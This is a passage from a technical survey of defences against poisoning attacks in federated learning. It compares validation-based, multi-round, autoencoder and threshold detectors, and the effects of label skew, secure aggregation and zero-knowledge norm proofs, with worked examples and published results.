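Very low entropy can also be a warning sign. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) presents a method for networks with no server that runs models on artificial inputs belonging to no class. An honest model should be unsure about these inputs, so the method treats a confident answer as suspicious. It is designed to detect backdoors, but a confident constant-output model would also have low entropy on these inputs. According to the paper, however, entropy varies a lot between honest clients when their data differ.

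### How few examples are enough

If every class has the same number of validation examples, the histogram alone limits how accurate a model can be. Let g be the share of examples that the model assigns to its commonest answer. Only 1/C of the examples belong to that class, so at least g − 1/C of the answers are wrong:

accuracy ≤ 1 − (g − 1/C)

If the images are split evenly among ten classes, a model that gives the same answer for half of them is at most 60% accurate, because that answer is correct for only 10% of the images. By the same reasoning, the random model in the table, with g = 82%, is at most 28% accurate, and a constant model is at most 10% accurate. The server can compute this bound without labels, as long as it knows that the classes are balanced. The bound doesn't help detect label flipping, which keeps the histogram of predictions balanced.

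With labels, a small random sample is enough to recognise a useless model. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If the server tests a model on n random examples, the chance that the measured accuracy falls short of the true accuracy by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Suppose the server tests each model on 100 examples and rejects those that score below 50%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would be rejected only if it scored more than 40 points below that, which has a probability below e⁻³² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same bound applies to the chance that a model with a true accuracy of 10% reaches 50%. Even with 20 examples, both chances are below 0.2%.

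Small differences in accuracy are much harder to detect. To tell a 90% accurate model from an 85% accurate one with a cut-off halfway between them, the server needs about 3,700 examples for the inequality to guarantee that the probability of each kind of error is below 1%. A few dozen examples are therefore enough to expose crude attacks, but not attacks that lower accuracy only slightly.

*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar difference in experiments on CIFAR-10. One labelled image per class, or ten in total, was enough for the defence to withstand an untargeted attack, in which malicious clients trained to increase the error. The defence needed 75 images in total when the attackers only taught the model to call horses deer. Valadi and colleagues recommend about ten images per class.

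A fixed cut-off of 50% works only once the global model has learned something. Training starts from random parameters, so in the first rounds honest clients' models may fail the test too. The server can avoid this by comparing submissions with each other or with the previous global model.

### Rejecting submissions by error or loss

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) proposed two defences that measure how each submission affects the global model. The server computes the new global model with and without each submission. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) removes the submissions that raise the validation error most, and loss-function-based rejection (LFR) removes those that raise the loss most. The server has to know an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, because it removes that many submissions.

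They tested both using logistic regression on MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation images. The attackers were sophisticated and had optimised their submissions against a particular combining rule.

| Rule used by the server | Rule the attack was built for | Error without an attack | Error under attack | With ERR | With LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
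| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

LFR removed the effect of the attack built for the trimmed mean, but it made the error worse in three of these eight tests because, according to Fang and colleagues, it can throw out honest models. LFR probably did better than ERR because leaving out one submission in 100 barely changes the combined model, and the loss reflects small changes that the error rate can miss. On 100 images, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, so many submissions look equally harmful.

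The poor results with Krum may have a different cause. The attackers sent nearly identical models, so if the server leaves out the one Krum selected, Krum can select another of them.

Crude attackers could benefit from the same weakness. If two clients each send a model bad enough to ruin a plain average, the error stays at about 90% when either one is left out, so each appears harmless under ERR. Running each submitted model on its own reveals that both are bad.

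Fang and colleagues didn't test ERR and LFR against random noise, but noise hardly affected the combining rules they used. They tried three rules on five pairs of dataset and model, and noise raised the error by at most three percentage points in 14 of the 15 cases. In the other case, which used the trimmed mean on images of cancer tissue, the error rose from 17% to 25%.

FedVal runs each submitted model separately and doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. For each class, the server compares the model's loss with the average across all submissions, and it gives more weight to classes on which the submissions do badly. A client whose model does well on a rare class can therefore score well even if the model is mediocre on other classes. A constant model does well on one class and badly on all the others, so it should score low. The global model still learned when 80% of the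 clients were malicious, while LFR failed at 40%.

FedVal compares submissions with an average, so one terrible model can make other bad models look acceptable. This can happen in classification too, because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit unless the software imposes one. Valadi and colleagues consider the problem mostly irrelevant for classification because they argue that the loss has an inherent limit. But adding 1,000 to one bias would produce a loss of about 900, so the server should cap the loss before averaging.

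### Signs in the last layers

The server can learn something about a model's predictions without running it. *FL-Defender* (2022) points out that errors in a model's outputs directly affect the gradients of the last layer's weights and biases. Training on a single label, for example, shifts those biases.

*Efficient Detection of Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning Using Last Layer Biases* (Jebreel, Blanco-Justicia and Sánchez, 2020) describes a method that examines only the last layer's biases. A digit classifier has ten of them, however large the rest of the network is. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method ran much faster than existing ones and detected attacks about as accurately.

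A server that checks the last layer's biases can easily spot a raised one in a list of ten. But an attacker who knows about this check can increase the last-layer weights for one class instead. Features are never negative after a ReLU layer, so large enough weights give that class the highest score whenever any feature is positive. To catch this, the server would have to check the weights too, or run the model.

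*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the features the model passes to its final layers, before it makes a prediction. The server runs each submission on one example per class and computes the cosine of the angle between every pair of feature lists. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines, including each list's cosine of 1 with itself. With ten classes, the score ranges from √10 ≈ 3.2, when the lists are all at right angles to each other, to 10, when they point the same way. A high score means the model doesn't separate the classes. The server discards the 30% of submissions with the highest scores and averages the rest.

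Early in training, this score separated good models from bad ones better with ten images than accuracy did with 100. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 15% of clients malicious, FedGraM kept accuracy between 72.6% and 73.9% under three optimised attacks. Accuracy with RONI, an error-based defence that Wu and colleagues attribute to Fang and colleagues, ranged from 48.5% to 70.4%.

FedGraM would catch a same-value model, whose features for each input are all equal, because its feature vectors all point in the same direction. It would miss a client that trains honestly and then raises one last-layer bias until the model gives the same answer to every input. This doesn't change the features, so the model would get the same score as an honest one. Wu and colleagues did not test this attack.

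In tests, attackers trained their models to spread the features apart regardless of class, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.0% when the clients' data were similar. Replacing the final average with a trimmed mean brought accuracy back to 72.3%, because evading the first check had made the malicious parameters more unusual.

### Cost and the source of the data

In their paper on learning to detect malicious clients, Li and colleagues object that testing every client with ERR or LFR is "computationally prohibitive" when there are many clients. Whether this is true depends mostly on the size of the validation set. In the Sageflow experiments on MNIST, each client trained five times on 588 images and the server tested each model on 1,200. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per image as running the model, so each test took about a seventh of the computation the client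 used for training. Testing on 100 images would take about 1%, which most servers could handle. ERR and LFR need more computation because the server also has to recombine the submissions once for every client.

Suitable data can be harder to find. Park and colleagues assume that public data exist, such as anonymous medical records released for research. *SecureFed* (2025) tests models on synthetic data instead. Wu and colleagues suggest that one of the data owners could act as the server, or that all the clients could contribute examples to a shared set, though a malicious client could contribute misleading ones. The examples also need to cover the classes well for FedGraM to work. In tests on all three datasets, it failed against one of the attacks when some classes were missing from the server's examples.

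An outside organisation can also do the checking. In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the server forwards every update to a third party, which trains a reference update on suitable data it holds. The third party scores each update by the cosine of its angle with the reference, rather than by testing predictions. It calculates the cosine using only the 30% of parameters that look most important or unusual, and gives updates with a negative cosine no weight. It also rescales all updates to the length of the reference.

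When half the clients sent Gaussian noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.8% to 73.6% if the data were similar across clients, and from 79.5% to 63.0% if they were very uneven. FLTrust, an earlier method in which the server holds the reference data itself, reached only 49.9% and 34.4% under the same attack.

The audit is only part of the reason for this result. FL-OA also changes how honest clients train so that their updates are more alike, and without those changes its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the same attack fell from 43.0% to 33.3%.

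The third party could also run prediction tests, but it would need to account for class imbalance in its data. In one of the uneven settings that Zhang and colleagues describe, about 79% of its 382 images came from a single class. A model that always predicted this class would be about 79% accurate on them. The average of its ten per-class accuracies would still be 10%, so the third party should use that average when its data are unbalanced.

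All these methods require someone to see each client's submission, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Park and colleagues leave this conflict as an open problem. Outsourcing the audit makes the conflict worse, because a second organisation then sees every update.

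## Detecting a malicious client over several rounds

The checks so far use submissions from a single round. If the same clients keep returning, the server can also keep a record of each one, so that it doesn't exclude an honest client over one odd submission or trust an attacker after one that looks normal. The server soon builds up such records for ten hospitals that take part in every round. Records build up much more slowly if the server picks 1,000 phones per round from a million, because each phone takes part only about once in 1,000 rounds.

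### The median-based detector

Shalom and colleagues designed a detector that works as follows:

1. In round t, the server subtracts the parameters that client j sent in the previous round from those it sends now. This gives the client's change, Dⱼ(t) = Wⱼ(t) − Wⱼ(t − 1). It isn't the same as the client's update, which is the difference from the global model.
2. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of the other clients' changes and subtracts it from Dⱼ(t).
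3. It keeps only the largest entry of the result, ignoring the sign: Uⱼ(t) = max |Dⱼ(t) − median{Dₗ(t) : l ≠ j}|.
4. It averages Uⱼ(t) over an interval of T rounds and flags the client if the average exceeds δ·√N, where N is the number of clients and δ is a constant that the server chooses.
5. It sets dₖ = 1 if it flagged the client in interval k and dₖ = 0 otherwise. After K intervals, it excludes the client from the next one if (d₁ + … + d_K)/K is more than 1/2.

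The server keeps computing the statistic for excluded clients and readmits them when the share of flagged intervals drops below one half.

Here is one round with five clients and two parameters, in which E is the attacker.

| Client | Change | Median of the others' changes | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.015, −0.005) | 0.005 |
| B | (0.01, −0.02) | (0.02, −0.005) | 0.015 |
| C | (0.03, −0.01) | (0.015, −0.005) | 0.015 |
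| D | (0.02, 0.00) | (0.015, −0.01) | 0.01 |
| E | (0.01, 0.40) | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.41 |

E's change of 0.40 hardly affects the honest clients' scores, because it barely moves the median.

A client that draws new random parameters every round stands out just as clearly. In the network with 1,199,882 parameters, if the draws have a standard deviation of 0.05, the change from one round to the next has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and its largest entry is about 0.37. If an honest client's parameters vary independently in each round with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest entry of its change is about 0.075.

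### Two lemmas and a majority vote

Shalom and colleagues state two lemmas about the detector. For one, they assume that most clients are honest and that their data are IID and sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some bell curve. They state that there are then values of δ and T for which the probability of a false alarm in an interval is below one half and the probability of detecting an attacker is above one half. The lemma doesn't give the server a way to find those values.

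The other lemma covers the vote. If, in every interval, the false-alarm probability is below one half and the detection probability is above one half, then with probability one there is a time after which the server excludes every malicious client and no honest one.

To see why a majority vote helps, suppose each interval gives the wrong result for a client with the same probability, independently of the others. The vote is then wrong only if more than half of the intervals are wrong.

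| Intervals | Rounds, at five per interval | Wrong majority if 20% of intervals are wrong | Wrong majority if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 25 | 5.8% | 32% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 25 | 125 | 0.04% | 15% |

A vote therefore turns a fairly good detector into a very good one within 75 rounds, but helps a poor one only slowly.

In a longer manuscript, Shalom and colleagues prove the lemma using an upper bound on the probability of a wrong majority, [4p(1 − p)]^(K/2), where p is the error rate per interval. For p = 0.2 this equals 0.8ᴷ, which is 33% after five intervals and 3.5% after 15, much higher than the exact figures. But the bounds for all values of K add up to a finite number (4 in this case), so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, only finitely many votes go wrong.

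The proof's justification for this calculation is that the intervals don't overlap. But the errors in different intervals may still be dependent, because the same client trains on the same data in all of them. It would be enough for the error rate in each interval to stay below some fixed number less than one half, whatever happened in earlier intervals, which is a weaker condition than independence.

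Voting removes occasional errors, but it can make a wrongful exclusion more likely when errors repeat for the same client. Suppose one honest client in four has unusual data and crosses the threshold in 80% of intervals, while the other three never cross it. The average false-alarm rate is still 20%, but after 15 intervals the server excludes the unusual client with a probability of 99.6%.

### Attackers that stop changing

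A client that sends the same false model every round has a change of exactly zero. The server can still detect it while the attack is moving the honest clients' parameters, because only the attacker's submission stays the same. In the earlier toy example, the attacker always sends 100 with 5% of the weight, and honest training corrects a tenth of the error per round. The honest clients' submissions change by 4.5 in round 2 and by 3.8 in round 3, but by only 0.3 in round 20. Once the global model settles, the honest clients' submissions stop changing too, and the attacker's score falls to zero even though its submission is still far from theirs.

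The proof in the longer manuscript depends on this point. Its lower bound on the detection probability uses the honest clients' average change, which it writes as

(nₐ/N)·(F − W) − α·E[∇]

Here nₐ is the number of attackers, F is the false model, W is the honest clients' model, α is the learning rate and E[∇] is the average gradient. The first term is the attackers' pull and the second is the honest correction. The proof assumes that their difference isn't zero, but they cancel when the global model settles, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Excluding the attacker helps only briefly, because the honest clients settle again without it. The unflagged intervals accumulate until the server readmits the attacker, and the attack starts again.

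This doesn't contradict the voting lemma, which requires a detection probability above one half in every interval. A server could probably avoid the problem by comparing updates instead of changes, because the attacker's update stays large after the global model has settled.

The attack that Shalom and colleagues tested is easier to catch than one whose output never changes. Their attacker phases in the false model, but the mixture it sends moves 29% of the way to that model in round 1 and a total of 59% by round 5. It moves another 11% in the next five rounds and 5% in the five after that. The attacker's changes are therefore largest in the first interval, when the server has no earlier record that could outweigh a flag.

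Under the same definition of the attack, an attacker could also behave honestly at first. If it does so for 100 rounds, it has 20 clean intervals, and the server needs another 105 rounds to flag 21 intervals and reach a majority.

### The experiments with the detector switched on

Shalom and colleagues ran the constant-output attack on MNIST 100 times, with intervals of five updates. Although the attacker phased in its false model, the global model still converged well. The same attack had succeeded against every size of network when the server used plain averaging.

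The experiments measured the global model's classification error, not how often the server flagged each client. A low error is good evidence that the server excluded the attacker most of the time, but not that false alarms were rare. When clients have similar data, a network of four honest clients and one attacker can lose an honest client with little increase in error.

The longer manuscript also includes harder cases. In one, five honest clients each held images of only four digits. In another, four honest clients held heart recordings from different patients, and the attacker pushed the model towards always diagnosing the same arrhythmia. The server detected that attack long before it took effect, and training converged as it would have without an attack. This is encouraging because the lemmas assume IID data, which these clients did not have.

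The manuscript also compares detection rates with false-alarm rates at different thresholds, for networks with 3, 5 and 10 honest clients. Detection was harder when the attacker made up a larger share of the network. One likely reason is that the server tests each honest client against a median, and in a network of four, the attacker supplies one of the three values used to compute it.

The published paper is five pages long and leaves the proofs to an extended version. The manuscript in a public repository of the US National Science Foundation contains proofs, but it is an unfinished draft that also refers to a forthcoming extended version. No journal version seems to have appeared.

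### Records with a shorter memory

A vote over all past rounds reacts slowly when a client changes its behaviour. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) instead uses a reputation score that is a moving average, with a weight of 0.9 on its previous value. If a client with a perfect reputation of 1 starts to score zero in every round, its reputation drops below one half after seven rounds, however long it behaved well before.

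In a test where 20% of clients were malicious, the attackers reversed their gradients from round 10 onwards. The server identified them within 15 to 20 rounds, and honest clients kept reputations above 0.85. Some attackers recovered part of their reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by sending honest updates for a while. A client with a reputation of 0.3 needs only four perfect rounds to return above 0.5, although the paper argues that the moving average prevents a rapid recovery.

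SafeguardSGD, a method from 2021, adds up each client's updates over the last 10 and the last 30 rounds and measures how far each sum is from the geometric median of the clients' sums. Because it adds before measuring, a constant deviation grows 30-fold over 30 rounds, while independent random variation typically grows only about 5.5-fold. Shalom and colleagues' detector instead takes the largest entry in every round before averaging, so random variation never cancels out.

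*Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) tests SafeguardSGD on images of indoor fires, using five clients with similar data, one of them malicious. The server permanently removes any client that crosses the threshold.

| Attack | Average round of removal |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.0 |
| Enlarged update | 2.0 |
| Reversed update | 3.0 |
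| Update reversed and shrunk to a tenth | 6.3 |
| Update shrunk to half | 16.7 |

The server needs no record of earlier rounds to detect noise, which it caught in the first round of every run. Such a record helps it detect the small, steady deviations at the bottom of the table. The server never caught a client that shrank its update by a fifth or less, but that did no measurable harm. With noise, the final model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on images with and without fire) was 95.5%, compared with 95.8% with no attacker.

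Removal is permanent, so the server can't correct a mistake. The sum would also grow for an honest client whose data always pull its updates in an unusual direction.

### Autoencoders

The server can instead learn what honest submissions look like using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a list of numbers into a much shorter list and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on ordinary submissions, the autoencoder reconstructs similar ones well and unusual ones badly. The server can therefore measure how unusual a submission is by its reconstruction error, the squared distance between the submission and its reconstruction.

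In their 2019 paper on abnormal clients, Li and colleagues fed an autoencoder 3,000 weights picked at random from the last convolutional layer of each submission, because whole models were too large. They trained the autoencoder on submissions the server had collected earlier. The clients were learning to recognise 62 handwritten characters, and each held the characters of one writer. Six of the 20 clients in every round were abnormal and either added Gaussian noise to their weights, reversed the weights' signs or trained to increase the error.

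The server used the errors in one of two ways. It could convert each error into a score,

A = (1 + error) / (1 + smallest error in the round)

and multiply the client's weight in the average by A⁻². If the smallest error is close to zero, a client with an error of 9 has a score of 10 and gets a hundredth of its normal weight. Or it could exclude every client whose score was above the mean. Exclusion made the model almost as accurate as plain averaging without any attackers.

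The paper also suggests the median as a threshold, which is a strange choice because, if all the scores differ, 10 of 20 clients will be above it whether there are six attackers or none.

In 2020, Li and colleagues switched to a variational autoencoder, which maps each input to a range of possible compressed versions instead of a single one. The server trained a model on public data and used the weights from each step as examples for the autoencoder, so it no longer needed past submissions from clients. The experiments had 100 clients per round, 30 or 50 of them malicious in the tests with noise. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, recognising handwritten characters and classifying the sentiment of tweets.

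The reported F1 score combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the server flags. It was 1.00 for added noise on all three tasks, so the detector made practically no mistakes there. It was between 0.97 and 1.00 for reversed signs, and between 0.87 and 1.00 for backdoors. However, the "public" data came from the test sets of the same three datasets, so they resembled the clients' data more closely than could be expected in a real deployment.

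### A threshold that always flags someone

The 2020 detector also excludes every client whose error is above the mean. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is above the mean, so the server excludes at least one client every round even if all the clients are honest. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) says that this detector wrongly flags almost half of the clients when there is no attack.

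This is compatible with an F1 score of 1.00. Suppose honest clients' errors are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Clients in the round | Mean error | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest | 1.0 | – | 50 |
| 99 honest, one attacker with error 10 | 1.09 | 1 of 1 | about 27 |
| 70 honest, 30 attackers with error 10 | 3.7 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| 70 honest, 29 attackers with error 10, one with error 1,000 | 13.6 | 1 of 30 | 0 |

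With 30 crude attackers, the mean error falls in the wide gap between honest and malicious clients and separates them perfectly. Tests with 30% or 50% of clients malicious therefore show the threshold at its best. With one attacker or none, the mean falls among the honest clients' errors. In the last row, one attacker sends such extreme parameters that the mean rises above the errors of the other 29 attackers, so the server accepts their updates.

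Li and colleagues tested their method with only honest clients and found a negligible loss of performance compared with plain averaging. That is plausible even if the server flagged half of the clients, since with 100 clients per round the remaining half may well represent the others. If the server only leaves flagged submissions out of the average, the false alarms may be tolerable. But one of the aims of the 2019 paper was to report abnormal clients, and half of these reports would be about honest ones. A vote over many rounds wouldn't solve the problem, because voting stops helping when the false-alarm rate reaches about one half.

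*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) still uses the mean as its threshold. It applies a coarse filter to find reliable models, trains an autoencoder on them, and then rejects every model with an above-average error.

### Thresholds that can flag no one

In *TinyGuard*, a method by Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), the server flags a client whose score is more than λ median absolute deviations (MADs) above the median, with λ typically between 2 and 3. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. In all four rows of the table above, a threshold three MADs above the median would lie between 1.3 and 1.6, so it would catch every attacker and flag no honest client. If honest scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 2% of them. The method fails when 50 of the 100 clients are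 attackers with an error of 10, because the median then lies between the two groups and the MAD becomes very large. A threshold at the mean, 5.5, would still separate the groups.

TinyGuard summarises each update with a short list of statistics instead of an autoencoder. The list includes measures such as the update's length, the sum of its absolute entries, its largest entry and the share of its length in each layer. A client's score is the distance between its list and the median list. In tests with attacks that included random noise, reversed updates and wrong labels, accuracy reached 95%. The detector's precision was about 0.80, so roughly one in five of the clients it flagged was honest.

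As written, the formula doesn't put the statistics on a common scale. For an honest update to the 1.2-million-parameter network with typical entries of 0.01, the sum of absolute entries is about 9,600, while the largest entry is about 0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the sum to about 48,000, which is obvious. Adding 5 to one bias raises the sum by only 5, which would be hard to detect unless the server rescaled the statistics first.

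FL-CLEANER also uses an autoencoder, but it looks for a gap between reconstruction errors instead of using the mean. The server runs every submitted model on 250 images and records the activations, which are the outputs of the model's layers. It subtracts their geometric median across the clients, maps the results to the range from 0 to 1 and passes them to the autoencoder. It then sorts the clients by reconstruction error and accepts them from the lowest error upwards until it reaches a gap wider than 30% of the difference between the lowest and highest errors. It rejects all the clients beyond that gap. When all the clients are honest, there is usually no such gap, so the server accepts them all.

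Ben Ghali and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used 100 clients with differing data, and 30 of the clients were malicious. They chose fairly inconspicuous attacks. The same-value attackers set every parameter to 0.01 instead of 100 or more, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The server caught every attacker in every scenario, including those who reversed or enlarged their updates, and flagged no honest client. Without an attack, it flagged fewer than 1% of the honest clients.

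One attacker with an extreme error could still hide others by widening the range of errors, since the required gap grows with the range. Squeezing the activations limits how wide the range can get. Under the 30% rule, the other attackers would need errors less than about a third as large as the extreme one's to stay hidden.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* groups clients by their models' loss. When five of ten clients sent Gaussian noise, the method reached 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on MNIST, compared with 12.2% and 11.7% for plain averaging. With no attack, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of plain averaging's on both datasets.

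The thresholds above depend on the other clients' submissions. Raza and colleagues derive theirs from public data alone, so the number of malicious clients doesn't affect it. The server trains a reference model on the public data and records its activations. It then trains a one-class support vector machine on them, which learns a boundary around examples of one kind and labels everything outside it as abnormal. To test a client's model, the server runs it on public examples and measures the percentage whose activations fall outside the boundary.

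They tried this on heart recordings and on sensor data of human activities, with two honest clients and one attacker.

| Data | Threshold | Honest clients | Same-value attack | Added Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | 25% | about 10% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Human activities | 30% | about 20% | 100% | 90.1% |

The crude attacks scored far above the thresholds, but honest clients were not as far below them. In another run on the heart recordings, an honest client with half the usual number of examples of one class scored 22.1%, just under the 25% threshold.

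## When detection fails or blames honest clients

The honest client that nearly crossed Raza and colleagues' threshold was short of examples from only one class, but many real clients have no examples at all from some classes. Most of the checks described so far also depend on conditions that a real system may not meet: the server can inspect each submission, honest clients add no noise of their own, the same clients keep returning, and most of them are honest.

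### Honest clients with a single class

Suppose a client has only images of the digit 9. It trains as instructed, and all its labels are correct. But because it has no images of other digits, every training step shifts the weights and biases towards 9, just as when an attacker labels all its images 9. After enough steps, its model predicts 9 for nearly every image.

*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) measured this effect on five clients after 400 rounds. When each client trained the global model on its own data, the model's accuracy rose on the client's common classes, dropped sharply on its rare ones, and fell to almost zero on the classes it lacked. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) likewise reports that local models often misclassify images from missing classes as one of the client's common classes.

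At the start of a round, an honest client that holds only 9s usually changes the model less than an attacker who labels every digit as 9. If the global model gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the honest client's first gradient for the bias of 9 has size 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the attacker has a balanced set of digits, the model's average probability for 9 starts at 0.1, so the gradient has size 0.9. The length of the update can therefore help to separate the two, but only if the global model is already good and local training is short.

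If each client has data from only one class, the global model may never become accurate. In *FedCC*, Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten clients a different class of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested fifteen existing methods, including federated averaging. None got above 12.7% accuracy, and guessing gives 10%. No client was malicious, but accuracy was about as low as it would be after a successful constant-output attack.

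A one-class client also fails the simplest prediction checks, because its model gives the same answer to every validation image. ERR and LFR are fairer, at least in rounds with few clients, because they measure how the global model changes when the server leaves out a client's submission. If only the honest client has 9s, the global model can't learn to recognize them without its submission, but should improve when the server leaves out an attacker that always answers 9.

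Distance checks have a similar problem. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that honest clients with data from only a few classes can send updates that point in different directions. Krum may then switch between groups of honest clients, or choose an attacker that happens to lie between them. A robust rule can therefore reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 clients with differing data and about 50 images each.

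| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.6% |
| Limit on the length of updates | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum probably does so badly because it keeps only one client's update per round.

Random noise remains easier to recognise than constant output. In Li and colleagues' 2020 experiments on handwritten digits, most clients had examples of only two digits, yet the detector made almost no mistakes when attackers added noise. Clients with different digits send different updates, but these updates still resemble each other more than they resemble noise.

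Uneven data also matter less if every client has examples of every class. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained three clients to distinguish attacks on a computer network from normal traffic. The types of attack were unevenly divided among the clients, but at least a tenth of each client's data was attack traffic. Without poisoning, all three clients were more than 99.8% accurate on their own test data. When one client flipped 60% of its labels, its accuracy on a shared test set fell to 84.3%, which a server could easily notice. This evidence comes from a single simulation in which the clients trained random forests, and the server pooled their decision trees instead of averaging parameters.

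### What the remedies cost

Some remedies change local training so that honest clients forget less. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* adjusts the class scores during training to stop common classes from crowding out rare ones. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* also protects classes missing from a client's data. According to that paper, both methods slightly lower a client's accuracy on its own common classes.

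In an example from *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation* (2023), one client has only the classes 0 and 2, and the other has only 1 and 9. Each client's model gets better at its own classes during local training, but averaging their models destroys much of the gain. The paper's method therefore groups clients with similar mixes of labels, averages only within each group, and joins the groups' feature extractors side by side. The final model grows with the number of groups, and the server has to learn something about each client's labels.

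All three methods were among the fifteen that failed in Ye and colleagues' test with one class per client. Their own method, FedCC, reached 67.3%. In FedCC, clients send predictions on a shared set of unlabelled images instead of parameters. Each model can also output "unknown", and the more probability a client's model assigns to "unknown" for an image, the less weight the server gives its prediction for that image. FedCC needs a public dataset, which in the experiments was a tenth of the training images with the labels removed. The final classifier also has to run all ten clients' models and combine their predictions.

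This remedy could make a constant-output attack stronger. Suppose nine honest clients each have data from one class, and a tenth client always outputs "ship" with full confidence. For a picture of a cat, the client trained on cats and the attacker each get a weight of about one, while the other honest clients output "unknown" and get almost none. The attacker then has about half of the total weight, compared with a tenth in a plain average. Ye and colleagues did not test malicious clients.

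Another approach is to check the client's software instead of its submission. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) finds that defences based on the submissions mistake legitimate updates for malicious ones when clients' data differ. With remote attestation, a device's hardware certifies which program the device ran. This check would accept an honest client whose data contain only 9s and reject a client that invented its parameters. But every client needs suitable hardware, and the certificate does not show that the labels are correct.

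### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation prevents the server from examining individual submissions. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its submission and the other subtracts. If client A's value is 0.4, client B's is −0.2 and their secret number is 57.3, they send 57.7 and −57.5. The server adds these to get the correct sum, 0.2, but each value looks random on its own. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the technique protects only confidentiality and cannot stop a client from submitting malformed updates.

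The server can still examine the sum of the updates and test the new global model. If one of 100 clients sends noise with a standard deviation of 200, the average contains noise with a standard deviation of 2, which is enormous for a neural network. The server can go back to the previous model, but it doesn't know which client to exclude, so an attacker that takes part in every round can halt training.

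The server can narrow the search by adding up submissions in smaller groups. Suppose it arranges 100 clients in a ten-by-ten grid and computes a secure sum for each row and each column. One client that sends huge noise spoils one row and one column, and the server finds it where they cross. Two such clients in different rows and columns spoil two of each, which leaves four suspects, two of them honest. The clients also lose some privacy, because each submission is now hidden among ten instead of 100.

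### Proofs that a submission is not too long

Clients can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an update meets certain conditions without revealing the update. The client commits to its numbers in encrypted form, then sends a proof that the server can check. The usual conditions are that the update's length is below one limit and its largest entry is below another. Honest clients whose updates are too long can shrink them before submitting, so the limits need not exclude anyone.

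Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, compare their own system with earlier ones:

| System | What happens when a client cheats | Rounds of messages per aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | The server leaves the client out | 4 |
| RoFL | The server has to abort | 6 |
| ACORN-detect | The server has to abort | 7 |
| ACORN-robust | The server leaves the client out | 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients |
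| Armadillo | The server leaves the client out | 3 |

With RoFL or ACORN-detect, a single client can block training by sending an invalid proof in every round. EIFFeL avoids this, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which is too much for phones. The number of message rounds also matters, because in each round the server has to wait for slow clients and some of them drop out.

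The proofs themselves are slow to compute. For an update with about 16,000 entries, proving both limits took 7.9 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 chip, and all of Armadillo's proofs together took about 15 seconds. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 1.2-million-parameter digit network would need nearly ten minutes per round for the two limits and 18 minutes for all the proofs. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider very large ones out of scope.

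### What a length limit stops

Suppose the server limits updates to that network to a length of 15, when honest updates have a length of about 11.

| Submission | Length as an update | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in every entry | 110,000 | No |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 1,095 | No |
| Freshly initialised model | about 78 | No |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 11 | Yes |
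| Training on a single label | often ordinary | Often |
| Global model with 15 added to one bias | 15 | Yes |

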